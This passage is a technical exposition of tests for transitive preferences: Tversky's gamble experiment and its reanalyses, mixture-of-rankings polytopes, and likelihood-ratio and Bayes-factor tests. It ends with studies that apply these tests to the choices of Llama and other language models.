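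Experiments have produced similar results. He and Natenzon report a study by Tversky and Russo in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. The inmates picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over one of a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had the same area, and the inmates chose each about equally often when comparing them. These choices violate the strong form, even though the rectangles have a true order and the inmates followed it more often than not. In another experiment, 21 students at the California Institute of Technology chose one gamble 95% of the time over a low-risk gamble that was worse in every respect, but only 78% of the time over a high-risk gamble that they found about as attractive as the low-risk one. Female frogs' choices between recorded mating calls also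 violated the strong form but satisfied the moderate one.

A chooser who fails the strong form may therefore still have one fixed ranking. The failure rejects equal noise and any model in which the choice probability depends only on the two scores. A failure of the moderate form is needed to reject Thurstone's model for every set of variances. Even then, the chooser may still have a single ranking, with unrelated error rates for each pair, unless the weak form also fails.

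Passing the moderate form also doesn't prove that the scores are noisy. In Tversky's "elimination by aspects" model, the chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and drops any option that lacks it. If x has unshared features with a total weight of 3 and y has unshared features with a total weight of 1, the chooser takes x 75% of the time. This model also has the form above, as He and Natenzon show, with the total weight of the unshared features as the distance.

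The moderate form is also more useful than the weak one for prediction. If x beats y 95% of the time and y beats z 95% of the time, the weak form still holds when x beats z only 51% of the time, but the moderate form requires at least 95%.

### Tversky's gambles

A rejection of the weak form would be a much bigger result than any of these, since it would count against every model with one ranking. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce one. He used gambles A, B and C from the earlier example and added two more in the same steps. D pays $4.25 with a chance of 10 in 24, and E pays $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. The prize falls from A to E, but average winnings rise from $1.46 to $1.83. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of one twenty-fourth was hard to see.

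Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and take the one with the larger prize, but to take the one with the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. People who follow this rule choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, but E over A.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, where they chose three times between each pair of neighbours and between A and E. Tversky invited back the eight who favoured the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and favoured E over A. They attended five weekly sessions and chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between. At the end of each session they played the gamble they had chosen on one trial, and its payoff was their only payment.

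Here are the choice frequencies of the first participant, who chose the row gamble over the column gamble in these shares of the 20 trials:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| B | | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| C | | | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D | | | | 0.85 |

This participant took the larger prize in at least 75% of the choices between neighbours, but chose E over A 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants broke the weak form, all in the predicted direction. In interviews afterwards, participants said they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

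Because Tversky chose participants by their preliminary answers, his experiment provides little evidence of how common such cycles are, which he did not claim to measure. He argued correctly that this selection does not affect whether a given participant breaks the weak form, because he tested participants on new answers.

Tversky used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether chance could explain the cycles. It compares the probability of the data under the observed frequencies with their probability after every frequency on the wrong side of one half is moved to one half. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. In the opening example with gambles A, B and C, 12 of 20 answers favoured C over A, and moving that frequency from 0.60 to 0.50 gives a statistic of 2 × [12 ln(0.6/0.5) + 8 ln(0.4/0.5)], or 0.81. This is below 3.84, the 5% significance threshold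 under the ordinary chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For the first Harvard participant, the pairs A–D, A–E and B–E contribute 0.20, 10.82 and 0.81. Their total of 11.82 exceeds the 1% threshold for three degrees of freedom, which is 11.34. Tversky rejected the weak form at the 5% level for five of the eight participants.

### Iverson and Falmagne's reanalysis

Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, disputed this use of the chi-square distribution. Regenwetter and colleagues report that, with the correct distribution, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant.

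The test is difficult because the rule is made of inequalities. If a true choice probability is exactly 1/2 and the rule requires at least 1/2, about half of all samples will satisfy the rule and have a test statistic of zero, which never happens with an ordinary chi-square variable. The correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, with weights that depend on the shape of the region the rule allows. Tversky instead set the degrees of freedom to the number of pairs whose observed choice proportions fell on the wrong side of 1/2.

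The published frequencies suggest another reason for caution. A fair test should compare the data with whichever ranking fits them best, and the ranking B, C, D, E, A fits the first participant's choices better than A, B, C, D, E does. The discrepancies are in the pairs A–B, A–C and B–E, and they add up to about 9.3, compared with 11.82 for A, B, C, D, E. For the second participant, the same ranking lowers the total from the 7.84 that Tversky reported to about 4.5, well under his 5% threshold of 7.81.

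One significant result among eight participants is weak evidence, because eight independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. But Tversky pointed out that such a test ignores the direction of the violations. Random wavering should have produced cycles in both directions, and all the cycles he found went in the direction he had predicted. In a second experiment, 15 selected students chose between college applicants. Their answers to sets of three pairs formed cycles 30.7% of the time, compared with the 19.9% expected if the weak form held. Many of these students therefore probably followed something like Tversky's rule, even though 20 answers per pair were too few to establish a majority cycle for most of them individually.

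The correction had little effect on the experiment's reputation. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. They also counted 110 studies published after 1985 that described Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice models. Iverson later co-wrote a Bayesian reanalysis with Jay Myung and George Karabatsos, published in 2005, that supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues do not accept that result either, partly because the reanalysis did not include a mixture of transitive rankings among the models it compared.

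## Tests for a mixture of several rankings

A majority cycle does not rule out a chooser with several rankings, as the mixture of rankings for gambles A, B and C showed. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic whose student offers her a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She always picks the one nearer to the room where she has just taught. Her ranking is alumni center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni center on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni center, library on Fridays. Over the term she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. The student sees this cycle and suspects that the academic is irrational, although she has applied the same sensible rule every day.

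Her choices have the same structure as a paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. Three voters rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, from best to worst. One majority then prefers x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x.

### The triangle inequality

The mixture-of-rankings model gives every ranking a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. As before, P(x over y) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. For three options,

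P(x over y) = p(xyz) + p(xzy) + p(zxy)

In Condorcet's example this is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 2/3.

The model says nothing about which rankings are likely, but it still restricts the choice probabilities. Consider the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x". No ranking makes all three true, so the average number of true statements cannot exceed two, whatever the mixture:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

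Replacing P(z over x) with 1 − P(x over z) gives the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Every ranking also makes at least one of the statements true, so the left-hand side of the triangle inequality cannot fall below 0. This lower limit is the same inequality with the options relabelled.

Regenwetter and colleagues contrast the academic with a colleague who picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices look more orderly, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. Someone who followed a ranking every time, even if the ranking varied, would have to pick the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

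### A cube with two corners cut off

The choice probabilities for three options can be plotted as a point in a cube, with P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(x over z) as coordinates from 0 to 1. Every choice is certain at the cube's eight corners. Six corners represent rankings, such as (1, 1, 1) for xyz and (0, 0, 0) for zyx. The other two, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), represent cycles.

A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so the possible mixtures fill the linear ordering polytope, the solid with those six corners. The triangle inequality cuts off the corner (1, 1, 0) along a flat face through its three neighbours, the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. Condorcet's example lies at the centre of that face. The lower limit cuts off (0, 0, 1) in the same way. Neither cut creates a new corner, so the remaining two thirds of the cube is exactly the polytope. With three options,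 any probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequalities can therefore come from a mixture of rankings.

The same is true for four and five options. Five options form ten pairs, so the polytope lies in ten dimensions. Its corners are the 120 rankings, and there are 20 triangle inequalities to check.

With six options, the triangle inequalities are no longer enough to guarantee that a mixture of rankings fits. Suppose the options are a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each b always beats the two a's whose numbers differ from its own, and every other pair splits evenly. Every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequality. But b₁ always beats a₂ and b₂ always beats a₁, so a ranking that put a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂ would loop from a₁ to b₁, a₂, b₂ and back to a₁. A ranking can therefore put at most one a above the b with the same number. In any mixture of rankings, the probabilities that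 a₁ beats b₁, a₂ beats b₂ and a₃ beats b₃ can add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5. Wasson and colleagues avoided such extra inequalities for their seven moral principles by having a computer search directly for weights on all 5,040 rankings that would reproduce the 21 choice probabilities.

### How the test relates to stochastic transitivity

Wasson and colleagues use two simple cases to show that a chooser can pass this test and fail weak stochastic transitivity, or the reverse. The numbers are P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(x over z), in that order.

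With (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), x beats y and y beats z more than half the time, but x loses to z more than half the time, so the weak form fails. The triangle inequality holds because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is less than 1. A mixture of xyz 40% of the time and yzx, zxy and zyx 20% each produces these probabilities.

With (1, 1, 0.5), the weak form holds, but the triangle inequality fails because 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than 1. If all of a person's rankings have x above y and y above z, they all have x above z too, so that person would never choose z over x, let alone half the time.

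Which test is harder to pass depends on how lopsided the choices are. The table gives the lowest P(x over z) that each condition allows when the other two probabilities are equal.

| P(x over y) and P(y over z) | Triangle inequality | Weak form | Moderate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

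The moderate form implies the triangle inequalities, so it is never the more lenient condition. If P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(z over x) added up to more than 2, at least two of them would have to exceed one half. Otherwise two would add up to at most 1, and the third could not bring the total above 2. We can label the options so that the two exceeding one half are P(x over y) and P(y over z). Under the moderate form, P(x over z) is at least as large as the smaller of these, so subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the larger one, which cannot exceed 1. Since P(z over x) equals 1 minus P(x over z), the three original probabilities add up to at most 2, which contradicts the assumption.

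For up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce the same choice probabilities as any model in the family that He and Natenzon study, including models with one fixed set of scores. The reverse is false, because the probabilities (0.90, 0.90, 0.85) satisfy the triangle inequality but violate moderate stochastic transitivity.

### One ranking with noise can pass as several

A score-plus-noise model that gives each option its own noise is a mixture of rankings, for any number of options. The noisy totals put the options in order, and with normal or Gumbel noise the chance of a tie is zero. In a Bradley–Terry model with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for x, y and z, the totals come out in the order xyz 38% of the time, yxz 23%, xzy 19%, and in one of the other three orders 20% of the time. Describing this chooser as having one fixed set of scores with noise or as moving between six rankings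 gives the same choice probabilities. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the chooser has several rankings rather than one set of scores with noise.

Failing the test doesn't rule out a single ranking either, because error rates can depend on which two options are compared, not just on each option separately. Someone who ranks x above y above z, and errs 1% of the time on each neighbouring pair but 45% of the time on x against z, has a sum of 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.55 = 1.43, so they fail the test.

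The mixture model makes no allowance for careless errors, which matters when one option is plainly better. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that if a researcher allows only rankings that put more money above less, even a 10% rate of careless answers will refute the mixture once there are enough data. Birnbaum's true-and-error model attributes the whole 10% to error if the same person reverses 18% of their answers to such choices when asked again. Regenwetter and colleagues also stress that the test concerns strict rankings, because the experiment forces a choice every time. Transitive preferences that include ties or options the person cannot compare are far more numerous, so failing the test does not by itself prove intransitivity.

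### Different mixtures, same percentages

Suppose one person has the ranking xyz half the time and zyx the other half. Another person has the rankings xzy and yzx, also half the time each. The two people never share a ranking, yet both choose each option in every pair half the time, as does someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

With three options, the mixture has six probabilities. They must add up to 1, so five of them are free, and three choice probabilities cannot determine five numbers. With five options, there are 119 free numbers and only ten choice probabilities. Statisticians say the mixture is not identified.

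The percentages still determine the total share of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, which is P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) − 1. This is because each of these rankings makes two of the three statements behind the triangle inequality true, while each of the other three rankings makes only one true. In Condorcet's example the total share is 100%, and the only mixture that fits is one third of each. When all the choice probabilities are one half, the total share is 50%, and many mixtures fit.

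The chooser may not even have rankings, as in the earlier case of a person who alternates between opposite cycles. The cycles need not be equally common. In one of Birnbaum's examples, a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 of 100 rounds, and makes the opposite choices in the other 34. A is then chosen over B with frequency 0.66, B over C with 0.66 and A over C with 0.34. The triangle inequality holds, because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below 1, even though no round is transitive. In the cube, this person is on the line joining the two cut-off corners, and the middle third of that line is inside the polytope. A mixture of three transitive rankings in nearly equal shares gives almost the same frequencies.

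### Tests on people

Regenwetter and colleagues first reanalysed Tversky's experiment, using a likelihood-ratio test with the corrected distribution. Six of the eight participants had choice frequencies outside the polytope. The participant in the earlier table broke six of the 20 triangle inequalities. In one of them, the frequencies for A over D (0.45) and D over E (0.85), minus the frequency for A over E (0.15), come to 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. With only 20 answers per pair, however, chance could easily produce violations of this size (p = 0.34). Only one participant failed the test at the 5% level.

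They then ran their own version with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without screening them for a tendency to cycle. They used three sets of five gambles. The first was Tversky's set with the prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00. In the second, every gamble had average winnings of $8.80. The third offered prizes such as about 40 movie rentals or 15 sandwiches. Participants chose between each pair of gambles in a set 20 times, with other gambles in between, and at the end each participant played one of their choices for real.

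This gave 54 sets of answers. According to the published table, 36 were inside the polytope, 16 were outside it by amounts that chance could explain, and two violated the model significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues consider two violations no more than chance would produce in so many tests. But both came from the same participant, each with a p-value below 0.01, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for that person's answers.

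Regenwetter and colleagues checked whether the test could have missed real violations by drawing 1,000 tables of choice probabilities at random from outside the polytope and simulating 20 answers per pair. The test rejected the mixture in 76.6% of cases. These tables need not resemble the mild cycles that Tversky predicted, so the figure is only a rough guide to the chance of detecting those cycles. The test has also rejected the mixture on real data, for four of 12 birds in an earlier experiment by Waite.

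A good fit can also come from choices with very little structure. One participant's answers to the gambles with equal average winnings were inside the polytope, yet they contained 49 circles among the 200 sets of three pairs, close to the 50 or so expected from tossing a coin at every question. A low number of circles would also have been weak evidence of consistent preferences, because random procedures for choosing among three options give transitive answers fairly often (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012).

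Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, asked in what way transitivity holds, since earlier studies had reached different conclusions depending on how they modelled variation in people's choices. The study used two sets of five gambles with the same chances of winning as Tversky's, which Song and colleagues later reused. In one set, the prizes fall from $25.43 to $20.35 as the chance of winning rises, and average winnings rise from $7.42 to $9.33. In the other, the prizes fall more steeply, from $31.99 to $16.19, and average winnings drop from $9.33 to $7.42. Someone who cares only about average winnings would rank the second set in the opposite order from the first. Wasson and colleagues count the study among those that found people's choices transitive under a suitable probabilistic model. As its title indicates, people differ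 in which kind of model fits their choices.

The test has since helped to separate changeable preferences from inconsistent ones in patients. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used five items in each category and 15 choices per pair. It found that ventromedial frontal damage was associated with less stable choices that still fitted transitive rankings.

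### Are people's answers independent?

The p-values in these studies assume that each answer is an independent draw from the same mixture. Birnbaum checked this in the Illinois data by comparing every round of choices with every other round. For 15 of the 18 participants, rounds further apart in time agreed less. If agreement were equally likely to rise or fall with distance, the probability of seeing it fall for at least 15 of the 18 would be 0.004. He took this as significant evidence against independent draws from an unchanging mixture, and showed how a gradual drift in a person's preferences could produce this pattern.

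Drift alone would not make a transitive person fail the test. If someone's ranking shifts during the experiment, their choice frequencies average over the rankings they held, which is still a mixture. Drift does affect the calculation of sampling error. It also means that the answers within a round contain information that is missing from the percentages.

For one Illinois participant, the polytope test did not reject the mixture (p = 0.09), but the answers within each round seem to count against it. With four of the gambles, here called w, x, y and z, this person chose x over w 80% of the time, y over x 85%, z over y 90%, and w over z 80%. These four choices form a circle, and all four appeared together in 12 of the 20 rounds. If each answer came from an independently drawn ranking, the probability of the full circle in any one round would be at most (3/4)⁴, or 0.316, and the probability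 of 12 or more such rounds would be at most 0.008. But there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, which gives more chances to find such a pattern by luck, and Birnbaum says the result may or may not be real.

Regenwetter and colleagues used percentages for a practical reason, which they explain in their 2010 companion paper. With five gambles, a full description of the response patterns needs 1,023 free parameters, compared with ten for the choice probabilities, and a realistic experiment would never observe most of the patterns. They put other gambles between the questions to make independence plausible. Birnbaum replies that nobody knows whether three intervening questions, or even 75, are enough.

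Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, disputed that the violations replicate. They also objected that the further tests of independence Birnbaum published in 2012 have unknown false-alarm rates, and reported that the Illinois data pass an established test of independence. If they are right, the published p-values are sound. Birnbaum's example with opposite circles would still be ambiguous, because the ambiguity comes from the percentages themselves.

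The two sides disagree much more about methods than about whether people's preferences are transitive. Birnbaum also found very little evidence of the cycles Tversky described, and thought most of the Illinois participants had a single transitive order with some errors. In an earlier experiment with 327 people and similar gambles, he and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% were truly intransitive.

The dispute does not arise for separate calls to a language model, because their answers are independent by design. Grouping the answers into rounds therefore gives no information beyond the choice percentages. If a mixture of transitive rankings and a mixture of cycles give the same choice probabilities, no number of calls can tell them apart.

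## Judging consistency from a limited number of samples

The tests concern choice probabilities, but an experimenter observes only how often each option is chosen. A consistent chooser can therefore look inconsistent by chance, and someone who chooses by tossing a coin can look consistent.

### False cycles

Suppose a chooser answers every question by tossing a fair coin, and an experimenter asks about each of the three pairs formed from three options 21 times. An odd number of answers rules out ties, so each pair's majority is equally likely to go either way. Two of the eight possible patterns of majorities are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time, even though true probabilities of one half satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Asking 2,001 times instead of 21 leaves this rate unchanged. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns of majorities, of which only 120 correspond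 to rankings, so at least one cycle appears 88% of the time.

If the chooser has even a slight preference, collecting more answers makes a cycle less likely. Suppose someone ranks x above y above z and picks the higher-ranked option in each pair 55% of the time. If q is the chance that the majority of answers for a pair favors the higher-ranked option, the majorities form a cycle with probability q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)², which simplifies to q(1 − q). With 21 answers per pair, q is about 0.68 and a cycle appears 22% of the time. This falls to 7% with 201 answers and below 0.1% with 1,001.

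Tversky's gambles are prone to this problem. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the gambles in some pairs are so hard to tell apart that people may have chosen each one about half the time.

Some researchers compare choices with coin tosses. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, female fish could spend time in front of either of two males, and the researchers counted the male with more than half of the time as preferred. They then tested whether more than six in eight females had a transitive order over three males, because coin tosses would produce a transitive order six times in eight on average. A result above that baseline rules out coin tossing, but it doesn't show how strong or stable the preferences are.

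### Why the number of cycles misleads

Regenwetter and colleagues give an example in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 101. One person prefers the larger of any two numbers, except that she prefers 0 to 2. Her preferences contain one cycle, because she prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 to 2. Another person's only exception is that he prefers 0 to 101, and his preferences contain 100 cycles, one for each number in between. Yet reversing a single preference would give either of them a perfect ranking.

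Counting broken inequalities has the same defect. Tversky's first participant broke six triangle inequalities and his fifth broke only one, but the fifth participant's answers are slightly harder to reconcile with a mixture of rankings (p = 0.20, compared with 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues compare this to tossing ten coins 20 times each. If every coin lands heads about ten times but none exactly ten, there is no reason to think any of them is unfair, but if one lands heads all 20 times, there is a very good reason to doubt that it is fair, however the other nine land.

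In the Illinois experiment, the two sets of answers that significantly violated the mixture model contained 29 and 46 circles out of a possible 100. The other 52 sets contained between 0 and 55. Twelve of these had more than 29 circles, and six of the twelve fitted the model perfectly.

Kalenscher and colleagues devised an "index of intransitivity" for their brain study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raised a similar objection to this index in a commentary with the same title. The index was not based on a model of choice, so they reclassified the participants using the mixture model and weak stochastic transitivity.

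Cycle counts still appear in evaluations of AI systems. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model called JEV compare 80 responses in pairs, and reports 639 circles among the 82,160 possible sets of three. Kendall's coefficient of consistence was 0.97, which is 1 minus the number of circles divided by the largest possible number, here 21,320. The rate of circles is far below the 25% expected if every choice were a coin flip, but either firm cyclic preferences or wavering over near-ties could produce 639 circles. The study's check on order suggests wavering. When the experimenters swapped the two statements, JEV changed its winner in 37% of the pairs where it had given its choice a probability below 0.50, and in virtually none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95. Most of the circles therefore probably involve close pairs.

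### Significance tests when the limits are inequalities

The likelihood-ratio statistic described earlier measures how badly the data break a rule. Converting it into a p-value requires knowing how large it would be by chance.

With a single limit, the statistic is zero in half of all large samples when the true probabilities lie exactly on the limit. The p-value is therefore half the ordinary chi-square p-value for one degree of freedom, as in Iverson and Falmagne's correction. The statistic for Tversky's fifth participant is 0.71, which an ordinary chi-square variable exceeds 40% of the time, so the p-value is 0.20. Halving the p-value also lowers the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 2.71.

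If two limits meet at a right angle, a quarter of samples satisfy both, and the statistic is zero. Half break one limit, and the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The remaining quarter break both, and the distribution has two degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold for this mixture is 4.23, compared with 5.99 for an ordinary chi-square with two degrees of freedom. The faces of the linear ordering polytope meet at various angles, so Regenwetter and colleagues calculate the weights from its shape near the best-fitting point. For Tversky's first participant, they give weights of 0.41 to one degree of freedom and 0.44 to two, with small weights on zero, three and four.

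For weak stochastic transitivity with three options, moving any one of the three majorities to one half removes a cycle. The statistic therefore depends on the closest majority, however lopsided the other two are. In the opening example with gambles A, B and C, the closest majority is 12 to 8 for C over A, which gives a statistic of 0.81.

This test very rarely judges someone who chooses by coin toss to be inconsistent. The statistic exceeds the 2.71 threshold only if all three choice frequencies are well away from one half, which happens by chance about 10% of the time for each, and they also form a cycle, which has a probability of 0.25. In large samples, the probability of a false alarm is therefore about 0.25 × 0.1³, or one in 4,000.

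With few answers per pair, the test is likely to miss real but mild cycles. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of picking x over y, y over z, and z over x. With 20 answers per pair, the statistic exceeds 2.71 only if all three majorities are at least 14 to 6, which has a probability of 0.25³, or 1.6%. With 200 answers per pair, the chance of detection is about 70%.

A significance test also cannot provide evidence for a rule. Any frequencies inside the region the rule permits fit perfectly, whether that region is tiny or covers nearly all possible frequencies. This is why *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used statistical software only for patients whose choice percentages violated a triangle inequality.

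### Bayes factors and their ceilings

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against a rule. It measures how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. Here, the rule is compared with an unconstrained model that has a uniform prior, meaning that every combination of choice probabilities is treated as equally likely before any data are collected.

The constrained model spreads the same prior over the permitted region R only. If R takes up a share c of the whole space, the prior inside it becomes 1/c times as dense. Write L(p) for the probability of the data when the choice probabilities are p. Then

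P(data, constrained) = (1/c) ∫ L(p) dp, over R only

P(data, unconstrained) = ∫ L(p) dp, over the whole space

Dividing the first integral by the second gives the posterior share of R, which is the probability, given the data, that the choice probabilities lie in it. Hence

Bayes factor = posterior share of R / prior share of R

Software usually estimates the two shares by drawing many random points from the prior and from the posterior and counting how many fall in R.

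For weak stochastic transitivity with three options, the calculation needs only a binomial table. In the opening example, A won 14 of 20 answers against B, B won 13 of 20 against C, and C won 12 of 20 against A. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probabilities that these majorities are genuine are 0.961, 0.905 and 0.808. Their product, 0.703, is the probability of a cycle in the observed direction, and the opposite cycle adds less than 0.001. The weak form therefore has a posterior share of 0.296 and a prior share of 0.75, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.39, mild evidence against it. For the mixture of rankings, the prior and posterior shares are both close to 0.7, so the Bayes factor is about 1. Sixty answers with an obvious majority cycle thus provide very little evidence about either model. Ten times as many answers in the same proportions would lower the weak form's Bayes factor to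 about 0.003 and raise the mixture's to 1.24.

The mixture's Bayes factor can't rise much further. A Bayes factor of this kind is at most 1/c, because a posterior share can't exceed 1.

For the weak form with three options, halving the cube of choice probabilities along each axis gives eight smaller cubes, one for each pattern of majorities. Six of those patterns are rankings, so c is 6/8. With five options, c is 120/1,024. For the mixture with three options, the triangle inequalities leave two thirds of the cube, so c is 2/3. With five options, Song and colleagues put c at 5%.

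| | Prior share | Largest Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form, three options | 75% | 1.33 |
| Mixture, three options | 67% | 1.5 |
| Weak form, five options | 11.7% | 8.5 |
| Mixture, five options | about 5% | about 20 |

Song and colleagues follow a common convention that evidence for a model is "substantial" if the Bayes factor is above 3.16. With three options, neither model can reach that level, however many answers are collected. With four options, the weak form can't reach it either, because 24 of the 64 possible patterns are rankings, which limits the Bayes factor to 64/24, or about 2.67. Evidence against a model has no such limit, because the model's posterior share can shrink towards zero.

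The maximum possible Bayes factor rises quickly as the region shrinks. For the seven moral principles in the study by Wasson and colleagues, a test of the weak form could produce a Bayes factor of up to 416. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) gives a maximum of about 2,187 for an experiment in which people could also express indifference. Some Bayes factors in that experiment came much closer to the maximum than others, because when choice frequencies are near the edge of a region, part of the posterior falls outside it.

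All these figures depend on the prior. Suppose a researcher expects every choice probability to lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and spreads the prior evenly over that range. With three options, the weak form still covers 75% of the prior, but the mixture now covers 96%, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 1.04. Answers that seemed to favour a mixture under the uniform prior would then give it almost no support.

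### How an even coin earns support for a mixture of rankings

A chooser that flips a fair coin is at the centre of the cube, where every choice probability is 1/2. The expression in the triangle inequality then equals 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, midway between its limits of 0 and 1, so no chooser can be deeper inside the mixture region.

For the weak form, the same point is the corner where all eight smaller cubes meet. If the answers for every pair split exactly evenly, the posterior is symmetric around the centre, so each small cube holds an eighth of it, however many answers there are. The six cubes that satisfy the weak form therefore hold 6/8 of the posterior, the same as their share of the prior, and the Bayes factor stays at 1.

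Here are the values that the two Bayes factors approach for different choosers as the number of answers grows, with three options:

| Chooser | Weak form | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Splits every pair evenly | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Follows one ranking 75% of the time on each pair | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Always follows one ranking | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Has the probabilities in the opening table | 0 | 1.50 |
| Always follows a cycle | 0 | 0 |

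The third chooser's choices support a mixture less strongly than the coin's do, because a chooser who never deviates from a ranking is at a corner of the polytope, and about a quarter of the posterior around that corner violates the triangle inequality. The comparison between the two Bayes factors therefore partly reflects how decisive the chooser is. Near-even choices favour the mixture, and near-certain choices that follow a ranking favour the weak form.

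With five options, a chooser that flips a coin has a much larger advantage. If each of the ten pairs splits 10 to 10, at least 95% of the posterior lies inside the mixture region, and the Bayes factor is about 19. Real coin tosses vary around that even split, which lowers the Bayes factor, but it still averages at least 11. By the usual convention, this is substantial evidence for "a mixture of transitive preferences", even though the chooser has no preferences.

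Most combinations of choice probabilities break the triangle inequalities, so satisfying them is genuine evidence in a narrow sense. But choosing by coin flip also satisfies them, so it is a mistake to treat a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) criticises the same step on theoretical grounds, arguing that although many decision theorists regard anyone who fits the mixture model as rational, none of the known axioms for that model looks like a criterion of rationality.

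### Ten Llama models and 600 Bayes factors

Song and colleagues applied both tests to language models in 2025. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. The chat and instruct versions have had extra training. The gambles came in five sets of five, with three sets from Tversky and two from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. Song and colleagues wrote the gambles in six formats, with the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign.

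Running ten seeds for each order of each pair produced 60,000 trials. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders and calculated a Bayes factor for the weak form and another for the mixture in every combination of model, gamble set and format. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as a failure and anything between 0.316 and 3.16 as inconclusive.

Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were failures, ten for the mixture and one for the weak form. All came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Eight occurred when the prompt gave percentages, and in six of those the prompt also used a dollar sign. Only one involved Tversky's original gambles. The mixture was the better model in most cases, and consistently for the base models. The weak form did better overall only for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct.

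Song and colleagues conclude that the models generally satisfied transitivity, but their test requires strong evidence to count a result as a failure. Under a uniform prior, the posterior share must fall below 3.7% for the weak form or 1.6% for the mixture, and 20 answers per pair will seldom bring it that low unless the choices are lopsided. The 589 results not counted as failures also include any inconclusive ones, and a model that splits every pair evenly would be inconclusive on the weak form every time.

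One gamble set may have been easier than intended. The published list for Tversky's second set gives gambles D and E chances of winning of 10 and 11 in 24, while C has a larger prize and a 12 in 24 chance. If the models saw these numbers, C was better than D and E in both prize and chance of winning. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), a follow-up study, lists the chances for D and E as 14 and 16 in 24, so the earlier figures may be a misprint.

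### Were the base models close to even?

The base models' preference for the mixture could have the same explanation as the coin result. This is an inference, because the published summary gives Bayes factors but not the counts for each pair.

Near-even choices would explain why no base model failed. Choices violate a triangle inequality only if P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(z over x) average more than two thirds. With five options, a model whose choice probabilities all lie between one third and two thirds cannot violate the mixture model, no matter how many majority cycles it has. Song and colleagues suggest that chat and instruct models failed because their extra training made their answers more variable. If they mean variation between repeats of the same question, this should make failure less likely, since more variable answers are closer to even. It seems more likely that the training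 led to failures by making the models' choices more decisive.

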